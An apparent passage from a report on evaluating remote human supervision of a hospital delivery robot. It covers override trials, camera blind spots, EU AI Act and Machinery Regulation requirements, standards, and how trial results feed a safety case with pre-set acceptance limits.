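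The paper also reports about 17 emergency interventions per 100 m with AURA. If the robot travelled at 1 m/s, those interventions would total 1.7 seconds of human control, or a tenth of a second each. People can't take over and hand back a robot that quickly, so the figure may count control steps instead of separate takeovers. The advertised 44% cut in takeover frequency comes instead from recorded video, where software decided when a person would have taken over. Neither result shows whether the operators stepped in when they should have, since takeovers would also fall if operators stopped paying attention.

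Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, let both the operator and a program switch between manual and autonomous driving. In simulation, this improved navigation and reduced workload compared with letting only the operator switch. With a physical robot, they found that conflict for control between the operator and the program was a major problem. The same could happen if the delivery robot stops again after a release and the porter keeps pressing the button. A trial should count repeated releases for the same object separately, since they may show that the porter has stopped looking.

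| Study | Was there a shield? | Was the human studied? |
|---|---|---|
| Agbeyibor and colleagues, both papers | Yes, in one behaviour | Yes |
| Jimenez Cortes and colleagues | Yes, in two behaviours | Yes, but not their awareness |
| Jiang and colleagues, tunnel recordings | None described | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues, physical Spot | No separate shield, but the planner avoided obstacles | Yes |
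| Ma and colleagues | None described | No, only takeovers counted |
| Chiou and colleagues | No, a program switched control to improve performance | Yes |

### Deciding whether a stopped robot may go on

No participant in these trials had to make the hardest decision in supervising the delivery robot, which is whether to let it continue towards whatever made it stop. To decide, the porter needs to see what is there, and an ordinary camera may not show it.

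Suppose the camera is 1 m above the floor and its view extends 30 degrees below the horizontal. The floor comes into view only 1/tan 30° = 1.73 m away. The robot stops about 0.6 m from an obstacle, and at that distance the lowest visible point is 1 − 0.6 × tan 30° = 0.65 m above the floor. A toddler sitting there might be 0.55 m tall and would be out of view. The porter would see an empty corridor, just as they would if the robot had stopped for a reflection.

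A second camera near the floor would solve this. A short replay of the robot's approach could also show the spot, but not a child who had crawled there since. If the space behind it is clear, the robot could back up 1.2 m to bring the floor into view again. The screen should also mark where the sensors detected the object and show how old the picture is, because the operator's answer depends on what they can see, as it did with the robotaxi in Austin.

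The porter also needs time to correct a mistake. With the signal delays and half-second reaction used earlier, a stop command reaches the robot 0.8 seconds after the robot starts to move. At 0.5 m/s, the robot would travel 0.4 m in that time and another 0.125 m while braking. The total is 0.525 m, and the gap may be only 0.5 m. At 0.2 m/s, the robot would need 0.18 m to stop. Designers could also make the robot move only while the porter holds the button down, so that letting go stops it.

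To test the decision, researchers could give porters a simulated robot with the natural mix of 10 justified stops and 50 needless ones. The spot that triggered the stop would be visible in the live picture for half of each kind and below the camera's view for the other half. Separate groups would use the live picture alone, the picture with a replay, or the picture with a floor camera. All groups could release the robot, keep it waiting, back it up for another look or call the ward. In a few trials, a child would appear just after the porter pressed release, to test whether the porter was still watching.

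Researchers should record whether the porter had a current view of the spot before each release, as well as whether the release was wrongful. If a porter releases 12 stops without looking, and one stop in six is justified, about two of those releases would be wrongful on average, but there is an 11% chance that none would be. The wrongful override rate could therefore be zero even though the porter was guessing. Releases without a view of the spot are also likely to be more common than wrongful ones, so a small trial can measure them more precisely.

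## Judging whether the operator evidence is sufficient

An operator trial produces error rates with uncertainty intervals, and somebody then has to decide whether the robot may go into service. In the European Union, that decision is partly legal, and the law restricts remote supervisors so tightly that the delivery robot's release button would probably have to change before anyone tests it.

### What European law requires

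Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known rule on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system "effectively" while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended up to 27 July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These are requirements for design features and information. The article contains no mention of trials or of how to show that oversight is effective.

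Article 14 will not apply directly to the delivery robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery into a part of the Act where most obligations, including Article 14, have no direct effect. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and neighbouring articles, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

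The new requirements will matter to the robot's makers only if part of its safety system counts as AI. Yoo and colleagues' learned camera filter clearly would, but a shield that only compares a gap with a stopping distance might not. Calling an AI shield a comfort feature would be unlikely to exempt it, because the amended definition of a safety component covers parts whose failure endangers people as well as parts intended to reduce risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 treated these as separate grounds for classifying a system as high-risk.

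Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves a gap until 2028. Its example is a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show the driver why. The Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap with some rules on machine learning and logs. But the log it requires of safety decisions is only for proving conformity to an authority that requests it, so the driver might never see it.

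The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers the delivery robot. In the consolidated text from the European Union (2026), the robot is "autonomous mobile machinery" and the porter watching it remotely is its "supervisor". The supervisor may only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives the order.

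The delivery robot's release button conflicts with these rules because, for five seconds, it makes the shield ignore the object that caused the stop. An off switch for the shield would also conflict with them. The camera is inadequate too, because a supervisor must have a complete and accurate view and the camera can't show the floor just in front of a stopped robot.

The Regulation also requires that "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations". Read literally, this would rule out any wrongful release that could injure someone, however rare. However, the Regulation accepts that the state of the art may prevent designers from fully meeting an objective, and then they must get as close as they can. A manufacturer would therefore first use a trial to find out which errors are foreseeable. If six porters out of 60 release the robot towards a child-sized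 dummy, the manufacturer can hardly call that error unforeseeable, and has to try to design it out before relying on training or warnings.

The Machinery Regulation and Article 14 may be hard to reconcile. Article 14 requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to override a system's output, while the Machinery Regulation forbids operators from changing safety settings when this could create a hazard. If the AI system is the shield, a porter who overrides its output may be removing the protection. The Commission could resolve this by clarifying that a supervisor may always stop the robot but may never weaken the shield.

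The manufacturer must also compile a technical file containing the risk assessment, the results of any conformity tests and, where appropriate, a description of how an autonomous machine was tested and validated. An operator trial would belong in this file, but the European Union text doesn't specify one. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products. The Regulation's wording is narrower, covering safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory, so a manufacturer should settle this with a notified body early.

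### Standards for robots and autonomous products

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has formally recognised gains a presumption of conformity. ISO 3691-4, the main standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers many mobile robots in warehouses. It requires features such as reliable brakes and detection of people, and its detection tests use objects that stand in for parts of the body. It leaves the extra hazards of public areas to other standards, so it only partly fits a hospital corridor full of visitors. ISO 13482, written for personal care robots, fits that setting better. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and would matter only if the delivery robot had an arm.

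UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, instead requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks. The standard is mainly for vehicles that drive without a human supervisor, but its method also suits a robot that depends on one.

| Rule or standard | What it mainly requires | Test with operators? | Does it apply to the delivery robot? |
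|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design features and information for overseers | None specified | Not directly; matching machinery rules are due by August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Design features, a risk assessment and a technical file | None specified | Yes, from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Design features and tests of the machine | None of override rates | Partly, because the corridor is public |
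| ISO 10218 | Design features and tests of robot arms | None of override rates | No |
| UL 4600 | A safety case | Only if the argument needs one | Voluntary, and an imperfect fit |

A manufacturer could therefore meet the wording of most of these rules without measuring how often porters wrongly release the robot. The trial is still the most direct evidence about errors that must not lead to a hazard under the Machinery Regulation.

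### A precedent from aviation

In aviation, operator trials have helped shape a standard. The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft can't look out of a window for other traffic, so the aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system that finds the traffic and shows it on a display. During the 2010s, NASA researchers had pilots fly simulated uncrewed aircraft with several versions of this display. All of them showed where other aircraft were and where they were heading, and some also marked the headings and altitudes that would bring the pilot's aircraft too close to them.

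Pilots generally responded faster and kept a safe distance more often when the display marked the unsafe directions. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, drew on this work for DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems, which requires displays to show such guidance. The simulations also provided data on how long pilots took to decide and act. Researchers built those delays into pilot models and used these in much larger simulations to check whether alerts came early enough.

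The same approach would work for the delivery robot's alerts. Suppose its designers assume that porters brake within 2 seconds of an alert about a glass door. At 1.5 m/s, with 0.3 seconds of signal delay and 1.125 m of braking, the alert has to come 1.5 × 2.3 + 1.125 ≈ 4.6 m from the door. If a trial finds that it takes 4 seconds for 95% of porters to brake, the distance becomes 1.5 × 4.3 + 1.125 ≈ 7.6 m. The sensor's required range therefore depends on the measured response time, and a sensor that first detects glass at 5 m would no longer be good enough.

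Operators can respond differently in real work than they did in tests, as pilots' weak responses to TCAS advisories showed, so designers should keep checking how operators respond once the robot is in service.

### Can testing show that oversight works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. He wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. His criticism is therefore a reason to run trials, provided a bad result can stop the project.

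Green writes about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where nobody may ever learn what would have happened otherwise. With the delivery robot, evaluators can replay most stops and find out within minutes whether the robot would have hit someone, so they can detect a poor overseer much more easily.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they notice its errors and step in correctly.

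A checklist can miss the problem with the delivery robot's original design. An auditor could confirm that its porters get half an hour's training, are warned about trusting the robot too much, and can order it to stop. But the earlier calculation showed that a porter who notices a child just as the released robot moves off may be unable to stop it in time.

Empirical tests are expensive, and Langer and colleagues warn that the results may not transfer to other settings and that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests. The cost may be manageable here. A trial in which sixty porters each do one three-hour session would take 180 hours of work, which a manufacturer selling hundreds of robots could afford more easily than a small firm selling five. Transfer is a harder problem. A children's hospital has more people sitting on the floor than an office building does, so it may need its own trial,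 or at least a smaller one to check the main result.

Another objection is that without concrete standards, auditors can justify almost any oversight arrangement after the fact. A manufacturer could see that porters wrongly released 8% of justified stops and only then set the acceptable limit at 10%. Setting the limit before the trial prevents this, although someone still has to justify the limit.

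*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. In the porter's case, a stop command must take effect in time, the camera must show the floor, and the porter must be able to stay alert late in a shift and must want to protect people in the corridor more than to finish early.

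A trial can test the first two conditions well and the third partly, if the sessions are long enough. It's a poor test of the fourth because people who know researchers are watching will usually be careful. A porter who is conscientious during the trial may start to release every stop months later, after a manager complains about late deliveries. Certification before the robot enters service can't rule this out, so the hospital has to monitor releases during real shifts.

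In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say the Act divides responsibility for automation bias asymmetrically between providers and users of AI systems. The robot's manufacturer can improve the camera and run the trial, but the hospital sets the delivery targets and decides how many robots each porter supervises. A trial in which each porter watches one robot doesn't support a claim about porters who watch four.

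### Turning the trial into a safety case

Suppose the designers replace the delivery robot's release button and add a second sensor, a camera near the floor. The shield now stays on when the porter presses release. The robot backs up, scans the space with the camera, and continues only if it detects nobody. A porter can still wrongly release a justified stop, but the camera may catch the mistake.

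Suppose also that simulation shows that one wrongful release in ten still ends in a collision. Using the earlier formula, with a shield that catches 99% of hazards and a porter who rescues half of its misses, the break-even rate is

o = m(1 − d)/(d·c) = 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 5%

If porters wrongly release fewer than 5% of justified stops, the robot has fewer collisions when a porter oversees it than it would with the shield alone. The designers therefore set 5% as their acceptance limit. A hospital might reasonably want a stricter limit, because a robot that only matches a poor shield could still collide too often. Meeting the limit also wouldn't prove that the robot complies with the Machinery Regulation, because a notified body might want a better second sensor however careful the porters are.

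| Part of the safety case | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Claim | With a trained porter supervising one robot, collisions are no more frequent than with the shield alone. |
| Evidence from the trial | Porters wrongly release fewer than 5% of justified stops and catch at least half of the hazards that the shield misses. |
| Assumptions | The shield catches 99% of hazards, one wrongful release in ten ends in a collision, and porters on the ward behave like those in the trial. |
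| Observation that withdraws the claim | More than ten wrongful releases in 200 justified stops, or any collision with a person after a release. |

Sixty porters take part, and each faces ten justified stops among 50 needless ones. If the correlation between one porter's decisions is 0.2, the 600 justified stops provide about as much information as 214 independent ones. Before the first session, the team writes down that the robot passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the wrongful release rate is below 5%, fails if the whole interval is above 5%, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. The team counts stops whose labels remain uncertain in whichever way makes the wrongful release rate higher.

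| Wrongful releases | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 600 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.2% | Pass |
| 24 of 600 | 4.0% | 2.1% to 7.5% | Inconclusive |
| 66 of 600 | 11.0% | 7.5% to 15.9% | Fail |

The pass depends on the value used for the correlation. If the correlation were 0.4, the upper end of the first interval would rise from 4.2% to 5.4% and the result would be inconclusive. The team should therefore also decide in advance how to estimate the correlation.

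The pass also covers only half of the evidence the claim needs. The trial gives each of the 60 porters one planned miss to test whether porters catch at least half of the shield's misses. If 40 porters act in time, the lower end of the interval is 54%, which supports the claim. If only 33 do, the lower end is 42%, and the claim lacks support even with only nine wrongful releases.

The middle result is the most tempting to misreport because 4% is below the limit, but the data are also compatible with a rate of 7.5%, at which the robot would have about 0.12 collisions per 1,000 encounters instead of the shield's 0.10. If the true rate is 4%, settling the question with more data would take more than 400 porters. It would probably be cheaper to improve the camera picture or the second sensor and run a new trial. The team shouldn't keep adding porters and checking the result until it passes, since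 that makes a lucky pass more likely.

After a failed evaluation, the designers have to change something and test it with new porters, because the first group now knows about the dummies and the planned misses.

Once the robot is in service, the hospital needs a way to notice if the claim stops being true. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that show when part of a safety case no longer holds. If one robot makes 40 stops a shift and one in six is justified, it makes about 200 justified stops in 30 shifts. More than ten wrongful releases among those 200 would put the observed rate above 5%.

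This limit is deliberately lower than statistical proof would require. Suppose ten porters share the 200 stops equally and wrongly release 20 of them. The observed rate is 10%, but the interval runs from about 4% to 23%. A hospital that waited for the whole interval to rise above 5% would keep using a robot whose operators were probably making it more dangerous. If it acts on the observed rate instead, a false alarm leads to an investigation and a few weeks of staff walking to the robot and checking the floor before it moves.

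Somebody has to review the stops to count the wrongful releases. The log that the Machinery Regulation requires is only for the authorities, so the hospital should set up its own log of stops, releases and camera pictures, with rules about who may see it. It should also suspend the claim when an assumption changes, for example if a software update alters the shield or a porter starts supervising two robots.

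### Questions for a reviewer

1. What exactly is the claim, and which robot, software version, workplace and operator role does it cover?
2. Does the law allow the operator to do what the trial tested, such as releasing a stop remotely?
3. Did the people who will do the job take part, with the training they will really get, and how many declined?
4. Who decided whether each intervention was justified, and could they see how the operator had responded?
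5. Did operators face needless stops, real hazards and shield misses in roughly the proportions they will meet at work?
6. Did the team fix the acceptance limit, the main measure and the treatment of uncertain cases before the first session?
7. Does the confidence interval allow for several decisions by the same person, and would a higher correlation change the result?
8. Did the team look for errors that an override count leaves out, such as releasing the robot without a view of the floor or driving faster because the shield is on?
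9. Which numbers in the argument come from simulation or guesswork, and how far could each one change before the claim fails?
10. What observation in service would withdraw the claim, who is looking for it, and can that person take the robot out of service?
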